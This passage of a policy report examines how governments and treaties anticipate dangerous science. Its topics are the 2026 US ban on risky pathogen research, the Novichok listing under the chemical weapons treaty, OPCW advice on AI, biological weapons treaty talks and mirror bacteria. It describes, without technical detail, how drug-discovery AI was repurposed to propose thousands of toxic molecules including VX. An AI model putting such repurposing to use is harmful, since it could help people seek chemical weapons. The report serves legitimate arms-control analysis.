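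Other critics worry more about the policy's effect on research it was never meant to stop. Gronvall told *Science* that she thought it was intended "to put a chill on" anything to do with infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, as saying that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He had welcomed the 2025 order with similar caution, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

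The government replies that some experiments are too dangerous to justify, whatever precautions are taken. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) presents the ban as protecting American lives and national security. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, adds that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism.

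Salehi's version of the objection is overstated. Scientists can still track natural strains, test drugs and develop vaccines, and none of these critics names an outbreak that gain-of-function research helped to stop. The worry about ordinary research is much better supported, because NIH has already paused the tuberculosis and antibody projects. The government has offered an assurance about its intentions, but a scientist who risks five years without grants will care more about the wording. The fast review offers limited help because one of its two routes opens only after officials declare an emergency, and most preparedness research has to happen before then.

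Much therefore depends on the agencies' detailed guidance. The policy sets a deadline of 180 days for it in one section and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the review body. If these periods run from the policy's date, the guidance was due by 17 November 2026 and the review body by 18 October. If they run from its release on 28 July, the deadlines were 25 November and 26 October. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their review committees.

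By early December, neither NIH's guidance nor the names of the review body's members appeared to have been published. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still indicated that the flagged projects would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place. NIH is also rewriting its more general laboratory rules. In August, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the gene-splicing guidelines that date from 1976 with a policy for all biohazards, and took comments until 19 October.

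## Science advice for the weapons treaties

American funding rules cannot stop a foreign government that wants a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, are meant to prevent this. The chemical treaty has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and a Scientific Advisory Board that follows new research. The biological treaty has only a small support office in Geneva. Its members have debated creating a science body for years but still had none in early December 2026.

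### A ban on purposes and a list of chemicals

Under the chemical treaty, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. The ban also covers chemicals not yet discovered. The biological treaty bans germs and toxins in much the same way.

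Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the chemical treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare to the OPCW and how closely it inspects them.

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total.
- Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts.
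- Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas from the First World War that now goes into plastics.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Of these, 63 were at sites that handle chemicals on the treaty's schedules. The other 137 were at plants that make unlisted chemicals. The treaty also opens such plants to inspection if they make more than certain quantities, because some could switch to making weapons. A chemical missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, and an inspector might come across it, but nobody has to declare a small stock of it.

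### How the Novichoks reached the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. In September 1992 two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov, revealed the programme in the newspaper *Moscow News*, and the Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but its schedules of controlled chemicals omitted the Novichoks for decades.

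Mirzayanov published chemical structures for Novichoks in a 2008 memoir. Leaked American cables show that the State Department told its diplomats in 2009 to avoid discussing the book. In its advice for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board said it had too little information to comment on the existence or properties of Novichoks.

In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add several groups of chemicals, including Novichoks, to Schedule 1. These were the first additions since the treaty began, and they took effect in June 2020. Less than three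 months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

The warning dates from September 1992, though the Soviet Union had already demonstrated the capability in secret. The rule can be dated either to the general ban, which applied from April 1997, less than five years after the warning, or to the listing, which came almost 28 years after the warning.

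An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because a government that hides a poison will not declare it. But any undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical breaks the treaty, so an accuser would not have had to prove what the owner meant to do with it. Laboratories and customs officers would also have known earlier what to look for.

The main argument for waiting was that schedules are public, so adding a chemical would reveal to everyone that it makes a good weapon. That argument was reasonable in 1992 but much weaker after 2008, when anyone could buy Mirzayanov's book. By then, staying silent mostly kept the information from the people who might have prepared for an attack.

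### The Scientific Advisory Board

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's Director-General to set up a Scientific Advisory Board. The Director-General appoints its 25 members from people nominated by member states. Members serve as individuals, so governments are not supposed to instruct them. Each term lasts three years, and members can serve at most two terms in a row.

The board advises the Director-General, who passes its reports to the member states with a response. Only the members can change the schedules. The board can recommend action but cannot require it, like the American biosecurity board that advised on the bird flu papers. However, the treaty board has a guaranteed audience, because it reports to every review conference, roughly every five years, and the Director-General has to reply.

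When a subject needs more expertise than the board has, the Director-General can create a temporary working group of board members and outside specialists. The group on artificial intelligence had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. It met in person twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. All its members had to agree on the findings.

The board had been following the subject for much longer. It noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and recommended continued assessment in 2018. The working group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026, almost eight years after that recommendation, which shows that a standing body can follow a subject for a decade and still act slowly.

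### What the board found about AI

One of the group's main concerns was retrosynthesis software, which starts with a molecule and works backwards to find simpler ingredients and a way of combining them. Making a nerve agent used to require long practical experience, as well as controlled ingredients and special equipment. The group found that AI can now do some of the planning, including the choice of route and conditions, and can save time even for experts. Some companies sell these tools without checking customers' identities, and other tools are free to download.

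The second concern was automation. A cloud laboratory carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, and OPCW cites a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. A self-driving laboratory uses AI to choose the next experiment based on the results of the last. Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by watching who buys chemicals and equipment. A customer of a cloud laboratory may buy neither, so any suspicious signs may exist only in the records of the software company and the laboratory.

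The group made 16 recommendations.

| Area | Number | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | Keep assessing AI and automated laboratories, with exercises that test real uses |
| Outreach | 4 | List the companies that sell AI chemistry tools, make them aware of the risks and draw up signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process members' declarations, find anomalies and identify chemicals |
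| Staff and training | 5 | Hire data scientists, build a secure chatbot, simulate chemical plants and explore chemicals similar to known weapons |
| Help for members | 2 | Teach governments to recognise misuse, and pair countries that have advanced AI with those that do not |

Seven of the 16 recommendations are mainly about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work. That is useful to an organisation that handles many declarations in many languages, but it has little to do with anticipating capability surprises. None of the recommendations would change the treaty or its schedules, and the advice about software companies relies on persuasion. The group acknowledged that this is because the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

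The recommendation most relevant to the Novichok problem is to use AI to search for chemicals similar to known weapons. The group estimates that thousands of these might be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. It also wants to look for ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients. This could give members decades more notice than they used in the Novichok case, if they act on it. But the results would be as useful to an attacker as to an inspector, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely, and members would again have to choose between listing a chemical and keeping quiet about it.

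### The Spiez meetings

An invitation to Spiez CONVERGENCE led to the best-known test of whether AI could design chemical weapons. Switzerland started these meetings in 2014 to examine how advances in chemistry and biology affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organises them with a security research centre at the university ETH Zurich.

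The organisers choose topics that might affect the treaties and invite the people doing the research, from university scientists to employees of start-ups and multinational companies. Arms control officials join the discussion. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to think about their work differently. The paper is an insider's account, since its writers all belong to the two organising institutions.

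The organisers also return to old subjects, which lets them withdraw earlier warnings. Participants at early meetings feared that 3D printing would let people make weapons equipment and avoid export controls. By 2022, Brackmann and colleagues judged that the technology had not developed as feared. Few of the horizon scans have had this kind of follow-up.

For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new drugs. Its scientists later wrote that they had never before thought about how somebody might misuse their work. To prepare their talk, they tested whether their software could propose poisons. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The company made none of them. The scientists published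 the result in March 2022 with two co-authors, including Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

### What the test proved

The critics mainly argued that much work remains between predicting a toxic molecule and having a weapon. A model can be wrong about toxicity, especially for molecules unlike those in its training data, and many molecules that look promising on a computer are impossible or impractical to make. Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist and former head of the OPCW's laboratory, titled his reply "No chemical killer AI (yet)". Brackmann and colleagues, who include Invernizzi, accept much of this. They point out that ways of making traditional agents are already known and partly published, so an attacker could more easily copy one than develop a new one. They also note that any of the new molecules would still be illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion.

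If the software was right about only one molecule in 100, and a competent chemist could make one in 100 of those (both figures are invented), the 40,000 candidates would include four real threats. This supports the critics, because almost the whole list would be worthless and nobody could identify the four threats without a laboratory. But it also supports the company's decision to raise the alarm, because the treaty's members took almost 28 years to add even a few agents to the schedules.

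The test is strong evidence that software built for medicine can search for poisons, but only weak evidence that this makes an attack more likely. That depends on who uses the software. A terrorist group with no chemist gains little from a list of molecules it would still have to make, while a government laboratory might value an agent that no detector can identify. The Soviet Union had such a laboratory and produced Novichoks without AI.

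### Whether to publish it

The published article did not list the new molecules, but it showed that the search was possible. That knowledge alone could help an imitator, as with the first atomic bomb.

How much the article helped depends on how obvious the idea was. If every specialist had already thought of it, publishing it revealed little that was dangerous or useful. The scientists admitted that it had never occurred to them, which suggests that it was not so obvious, at least to people with good intentions. In that case the article was more hazardous but also more useful, because other companies were as unprepared as the scientists had been.

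Arms control officials heard the result at a meeting months before it was published, which gave them some time to consider it and reduced the hazard somewhat. The OPCW's board held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after publication. The article may not have prompted the workshop, since the board had been recommending attention to the subject since 2018. In 2026 the working group cited the test when discussing why software companies should check their customers and screen their models.

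Publishing the result without the molecules seems to have been the right decision. Companies could not have fixed a weakness they did not know about, and the OPCW has no power to inspect their software. A confidential report to the OPCW would have reached governments but few of the people who write the code. The case for publishing would have been much weaker if the scientists had made and tested one of the molecules, because then the headline alone would have pointed to something that works.

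### A trial run for the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to consider new science when they review it, but doesn't assign anyone to do this work. Review conferences take place about every five years. Between conferences, the work depends on what individual governments choose to do, as Brackmann and colleagues note. The WHO's horizon scan covered some of the same science, but it has no formal role in the treaty.

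Proposals for a science body mostly follow a "hybrid" model, with a group open to experts from every member state and a smaller committee that studies topics in more depth. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies, tested this model with the US National Academies, using AI as the topic. An invitation-only online meeting in November 2023 represented the open group. Then 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024 to act as the smaller committee, with another 20 people invited to observe online. The results are in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

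After three briefings, the participants discussed in two groups how AI might help or harm security and international cooperation. They saw the design of new proteins as immediately relevant to the treaty, because a method for designing drugs might also be used to design toxins. They stressed that AI produces only digital designs, which somebody has to turn into a living organism or a substance. They knew of no reported attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. They suggested a temporary working group, like the OPCW's, and a plain guide to AI for diplomats.

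The organisers considered the trial a success, and it showed that experts from 32 countries can agree on an account of a difficult subject in two days. But the InterAcademy Partnership notes that both meetings were by invitation only. The discussion was also confidential, and the participants did not try to write recommendations. The trial therefore did not address who chooses the experts or what they may tell governments to do, which are the questions governments argue about most.

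The online meeting was supposed to narrow the questions for Trieste, but the groups there raised many of the same issues again, which casts some doubt on the two-stage design. The organisers attributed this to the breadth of the subject. It could equally mean that the first stage had failed to narrow the questions, and a permanent body would need a better way to reduce a long list of concerns to one or two it can study properly.

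### How one objection stopped the talks

The Biological Weapons Convention has been difficult to strengthen since 2001, when the United States rejected a plan for inspections. That left members with no way to check each other's compliance, even though the Soviet Union had run a large secret weapons programme after joining. In 2022 a review conference agreed to set up a working group that would meet for 60 days over four years and cover seven topics, including science, verification, and international cooperation.

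By December 2024, the group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, thought two of the proposals were ready, one for a science body and one for a body to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. He wanted the group to recommend a special conference that could create both in 2025. UNODA records that one state objected but does not name it. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the meetings, identifies it as Russia.

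Russia argued that the working group's mandate required it to finish every topic before members could create either body. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference that wrote the mandate, disagreed. But the group works by consensus, so Russia's objection was enough to block them. The next day the chair told delegates that if they waited for everything else, the new bodies would "at best" be "born old". The session ended without the usual procedural report.

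Tying the topics together makes agreement harder in one way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the seven topics has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is then 0.9^7, or about 48%. A member that wants the science body therefore has good reason to pursue it separately.

Governments trade one topic for another in the negotiations. Many developing countries care more about access to technology than about science reviews, so the chair had paired the science body with one for cooperation. If members had created the science body alone, these countries would have lost some of their bargaining power. That is a fair reason to keep the two together, but not to make both wait for the other five topics. France and others considered calling a special conference anyway. The treaty's rules allow a vote, but its members have never held one, and most governments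 fear being outvoted on something else later.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

In August 2025 the chair presented a plan for the science body's reports that borrowed from the OPCW's board (CBW Events, *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections*, 2025). The group missed its December 2025 target for a final report and added a session in February 2026, where delegates settled on a committee of up to 25 members (CBW Events, *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice*, 2026). The draft resembles the OPCW's board in some respects but gives governments more control in others.

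| | Chemical treaty's board | Proposed biological body |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 25 experts | An open group, plus a committee of up to 25 |
| Who chooses the experts | The Director-General, from members' nominations | The review conference, from a list that the body's chair draws up from members' nominations (the idea gaining support in February 2026) |
| Who receives its advice | The Director-General, who passes it on | Member states, in annual reports |
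| Temporary working groups | Yes | Yes, in text agreed in August 2026 |
| How long it lasts | The treaty requires it | A review conference would decide whether to renew it |

In February, many delegations said that the experts had to be independent, and they discussed what should happen if one left. Most of these delegations wanted the chair to name a replacement, because an expert whose government can replace them is close to being a delegate. Under the text agreed in August, the member states would instead meet informally to decide.

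Delegates also disagreed about what the body should write. Some wanted reports with conclusions and recommendations, while others wanted a factual summary of the discussion that included each differing view. Guthrie thinks many of the diplomats had never worked with scientific advice and imagined that experts just answer whatever question they receive. But the wording of a question can shape the answer, and the experts may know that it is the wrong question. A body that could only summarise would find it hard to tell delegates that they had asked the wrong question. The Trieste report is a fair example of such a summary. It lists dozens of good points about AI, but a minister could not tell from it which to act on first.

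CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of the August session. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the figure counts words and the group had left some of its hardest problems until last, including a question about consensus in the science body. CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) describes the dispute over exports as probably the most difficult of all. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological technology, while exporting countries insist on judging for themselves whether a sale might help somebody make a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) likewise found progress on the science body's reporting schedule but deep disagreement about transfers.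 The science body could therefore fail because of the export dispute, which has little to do with science.

The working group was due to meet in Geneva for the last five of its 60 days from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*. If the members agree, the 2027 review conference can set up the science body. Bencini warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if they do not. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no clause on sharing technology, so a science body there would avoid the export dispute, but the countries that want access to technology would have less reason to support it.

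## Mirror life and rules made in advance

The Biological Weapons Convention does not stop a well-meaning scientist from building something dangerous. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned about one example, a bacterium made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and said nobody should create it without strong evidence that it would be safe. Nobody has, and most estimates put it at least ten years away. A US policy of July 2026 already bans federal funding for the work, whereas the first binding rules on gene splicing, bird flu and the Novichoks came only after somebody had shown the capability.

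### Mirror molecules and mirror organisms

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality, or handedness. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, the units of proteins, and right-handed sugars, including those in DNA. Molecules in the body bind to each other largely by shape, so an enzyme that cuts up a normal protein usually cannot bind to its mirror image.

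Chemists can already make mirror molecules, including large proteins and stretches of DNA thousands of letters long. These molecules could work as long-lasting drugs because the body struggles to break them down and the immune system often doesn't respond to them. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) lists several in clinical trials, including treatments for anaemia and brain cancer. A mirror molecule cannot copy itself, so a bad drug made from one would harm only the people who took it. Almost everyone in the debate wants this research to continue.

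A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which every handed molecule is replaced by its mirror image. In theory it would work like an ordinary bacterium, since its parts would still fit each other. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once, so somebody would have to build it.

A mirror cell would be dangerous because its molecules would fit poorly with those of other organisms. The immune system first detects microbes through receptors that recognise them by shape, and these might not respond. The enzymes that cut up an invader's proteins so that the immune system can learn to recognise them would probably fail too. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), James Smith pointed out that people born without just one of these pathways often die early. Most antibiotics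 would also fail, because they bind to targets of the normal handedness.

Outside the body, bacteria usually die because something eats or infects them. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 researchers, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that the viruses that normally kill bacteria would certainly not affect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium could not digest much of the food around it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the researchers thought these were plentiful enough for it to grow in many places. It might then infect people, animals and crops while persisting in soil and water.

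This argument extrapolates from what biologists know about single molecules. Nobody has tested a mirror organism, and a direct test would require making one.

### How the warning arose

The first warning came in 1992, when chemists at Purdue University responded to the first mirror-image protein by writing in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The remark was brief and the possibility remote, and nobody followed it up.

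In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls in Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. Ireland reports that the foundation then awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, but Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million. Chinese and European funders supported related research.

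The second examination of the danger began outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine biosecurity problems, including mirror life. Esvelt grew alarmed, and in February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who didn't find one either.

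By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, became convinced and joined in the warning. Glass did too, and said the discussions made him feel ill. Their article appeared in *Science* that December with a 299-page technical report.

Asking people to refute a claim is a better test than asking a panel to score it, because one good counterargument can settle the matter. This approach also brought in the specialists who had been missing in 2019. However, the people who chose the experts were already worried, and an expert's failure to refute a claim about something that doesn't exist is weaker evidence than an experiment.

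The researchers asked for a halt, but they wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, along with attempts to build cells of normal handedness from scratch. They also called for open research on the risks, provided it brought nobody closer to making a mirror organism, and for a worldwide discussion of whether to control the technologies that lead to one.

### Two years of discussion

Eleven of the 38 became advisers to a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith leads. The fund helped with many of the meetings that followed.

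| Date | Forum | The fund's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Roundtable at the UK Government Office for Science | None | A published analysis |
| July 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | None | A draft call for a precautionary global moratorium |
| 2025 | Conference at the Institut Pasteur, Paris | Partner | Discussion of the risks |
| 2025 | Workshop at the University of Manchester | Sponsor | Discussion of the technologies that might lead to mirror organisms |
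| 29–30 September 2025 | National Academies workshop, Washington | Requested and paid for it | A summary of individual views, with no joint recommendations |
| 3 October 2025 | University workshop, Washington | Paid part of the cost | Polls and a proposal for staged reviews |
| 2026 | Policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | Secretariat | A report to come |

More than 125 people, many of them biosafety officers or policy staff, joined the October workshop in person or online. In a poll by the organisers, Gillum and colleagues, 61% called creating mirror life at least moderately risky and 36% said they didn't know. Only 27% wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at mirror organisms, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

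Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list, among the day's points of consensus, that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. Their poll doesn't support calling this a consensus. Some participants may have changed their minds during the discussion, or may have disliked a formal ban while hoping nobody would do the work. The poll gives much better support for starting to write rules than for any particular rule.

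The UN Scientific Advisory Board went further in *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General published on 9 March 2026, which proposed clear "red lines" and a dedicated global forum. The board's advice does not bind governments. The Carnegie group is supposed to turn such advice into specific recommendations on where to put guardrails and who should act. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, the group's four co-chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and the president of the European Research Council. As of early December 2026, the group does not appear to have published its report.

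### A six-word footnote

The first binding rule on mirror life is a footnote in the American policy on dangerous pathogen research, dated 20 July 2026. The policy lists seven dangerous outcomes, and the footnote to the first, making a biological agent more harmful, reads "This includes creation of mirror organisms." A lawyer could otherwise have argued that a mirror bacterium would be a new agent, so creating one would not make an existing agent more harmful. Because of the footnote, federal money may not support research that seeks to create a mirror organism, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could follow.

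The rule came 19 months after the *Science* article, or 34 years after the Purdue chemists' remark. The article is the better choice for the warning, because the chemists offered no analysis in 1992 that an official could have acted on. It is unclear how the idea reached the footnote. Relman briefed White House officials in late 2024, but a new administration took office the following month.

Like the rest of the policy, the footnote does not bind a company that takes no federal money. Some private funders have voluntarily narrowed this gap. Ornes reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies will not pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. These refusals are effective for now because, by WHO's estimate, the work would need large investments. But the UN board expects progress with mirror molecules to reduce the cost and increase the number of people who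 could try, which would weaken controls on funding.

Other countries have mostly issued advice. Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that UNESCO's proposed moratorium has no enforcement mechanism. The biological weapons treaty would already forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, and Ireland reports that some policy researchers have suggested using it to ban all mirror cells. The treaty's members would have to agree, and they have so far failed even to create a science committee.

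The largest gap concerns work done before an organism exists. A laboratory that makes mirror components in a test tube has not created a living thing. If its grant application describes a mirror cell as the goal, the ban should apply. If the application describes cheaper drugs, officials have to judge whether the project carries a substantial risk of producing an organism, and the footnote contains no guidance on how to do so. Two teams could therefore get different rulings on the same experiment because they stated different purposes.

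### Where to stop

The dispute centres on the ribosome, the machine in every cell that builds proteins by following genetic instructions. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins, which chemists now assemble by slower methods. It would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. The disagreement is over how much more work it would take to get from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell.

Adamala thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward, and sees the ribosome as a natural place to stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, sees a wide gap between a ribosome and a living organism, and wants to use mirror ribosomes to produce medicines. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas, one of the best-known sceptics about the danger, told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382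 on his list of threats to humanity, but he also suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

People have proposed several other stopping points.

| Stopping point | What it would give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any project that aims to create a mirror organism | Almost nothing | A laboratory can state a different aim |
| Selling mirror DNA above a fixed length | Large orders, which few people need | It misses anyone who makes their own |
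| Making a mirror ribosome | A possible cheap source of mirror drugs | Scientists disagree about how close it is to an organism |
| Putting a mirror ribosome into a cell | Very little | It leaves the least time to react |

Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the first of these immediately and calls it a simple request. Fady would prefer that nobody make mirror ribosomes but could accept them if scientists never put them into a cell. The limit on DNA length, one of the ideas in Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, is the easiest to check because sellers know the length of each order. It would also barely restrict current research, since even a very small bacterial genome is hundreds of times longer than the mirror DNA chemists have made so far.

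Gillum and colleagues suggest "evidence gates", milestones that trigger a fresh review before work continues. These are effectively thresholds. With them, nobody has to decide now whether a mirror ribosome is too dangerous, but somebody would still have to define each milestone in advance and have the power to stop the work. Otherwise a laboratory could pass a milestone while a committee was still discussing what it meant.

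Several participants at the National Academies workshop thought even this much was too early. Karl Thompson said the evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, and Romy Chakraborty thought it premature to settle on ways to reduce the risk, though she wanted careful analysis of possible guidelines. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning and founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues that if people wait too long to discuss the research, it will already have happened. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, part of an October 2026 horizon scan for the European Commission, likewise treats now as the time to discuss stopping points. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has asked those who want to wait what would show them that it was no longer too early.

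The right distance between the first restricted step and a mirror organism depends on how long a rule takes to write. The United States took six months after the bird flu experiments to produce a policy and another three and a half years to make universities screen their own work. If a mirror organism could follow a mirror ribosome within two years, a review that began once the ribosome existed would probably finish too late, unless governments had already agreed what to do. If the gap were 20 years, banning the ribosome would block useful research and add little safety. The National Academies workshop listed the size of this gap among its open technical questions, and Joel Schneider, a chemist who spoke there, thought significant hurdles might remain.

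Charo drew two lessons from earlier disputes in biology. A 2015 summit on human gene editing called for a halt until there was "societal consensus", but never defined the phrase, so in Charo's view the halt was effectively a ban. Some early bans on human cloning were so badly worded that they also covered ordinary laboratory work. A rule against "mirror biology" would also be too broad, because it would forbid drugs that almost nobody considers dangerous.

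### When it might become possible

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, RAND, November 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. WHO, the UN board and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) all say it is at least ten years away, though Carnegie thinks that focused effort and money could shorten the time.

These estimates may agree partly because several come from one analysis. Ireland, for example, takes the same 10-to-30-year range from the 2024 technical report. None of the estimates includes a probability, so governments cannot tell whether the ten-year figure has a one-in-four or a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right.

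Zhu says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". George Church, a Harvard geneticist, is more worried. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published". Both statements can be true, because someone could start today and still be decades from finishing.

Oehm compares building a mirror cell to cooking, with mirror molecules as the ingredients and a method for building any cell from scratch as the recipe. As of mid-2026, scientists had neither in full. The method has since advanced. On 1 July 2026, a team led by Adamala announced synthetic cells that feed, grow, reproduce and compete for food, according to Zimmer and Hernandez (2026). Adamala hesitates to call them alive. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Synthetic biology* describes the result as the first cell built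 from scratch that can grow and divide.

One of the leading opponents of mirror life is therefore also helping to develop half of what it would require. The 2024 article supported this kind of research, which has many uses and does not produce an organism that immune systems would fail to detect. If a mirror cell needs both halves, blocking either one is enough to prevent it, so it makes sense to block the half with fewer benefits. But this puts the whole burden on chemists who make mirror components and on the controls that apply to them, so Zhu's objection is understandable.

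### Is the danger real?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be much less virulent than drug-resistant germs. In an article from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he criticised the technical report for including too little about the immune system's ability to respond.

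Other scientists note that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, occur in both left- and right-handed forms in nature, and that immune systems can recognise both. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington said that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, once shared some of these doubts, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at how the body first detects an invader, which must happen before it starts making antibodies. Perrin's animal studies do not settle this, since a response to a short protein does not show that the body could clear a growing infection. Early computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggest that few existing antibiotics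 would work. Even an effective drug for people would leave wild plants and animals unprotected.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement without anyone making a mirror cell. The centre is offering grants for tests of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work. Fady thinks the immune tests would not be hard for a laboratory with funding. Oddly, many meetings took place before anyone ran these tests.

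The ban on mirror organisms makes sense even if the sceptics are right. Suppose mirror bacteria would save drug companies $10 billion and have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe (both figures are invented). The ban is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than $1 trillion, which a severe pandemic easily could. The true benefit may be less than $10 billion. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) mentions stable medicines and long-term data storage among the hoped-for uses, but WHO thinks chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine.

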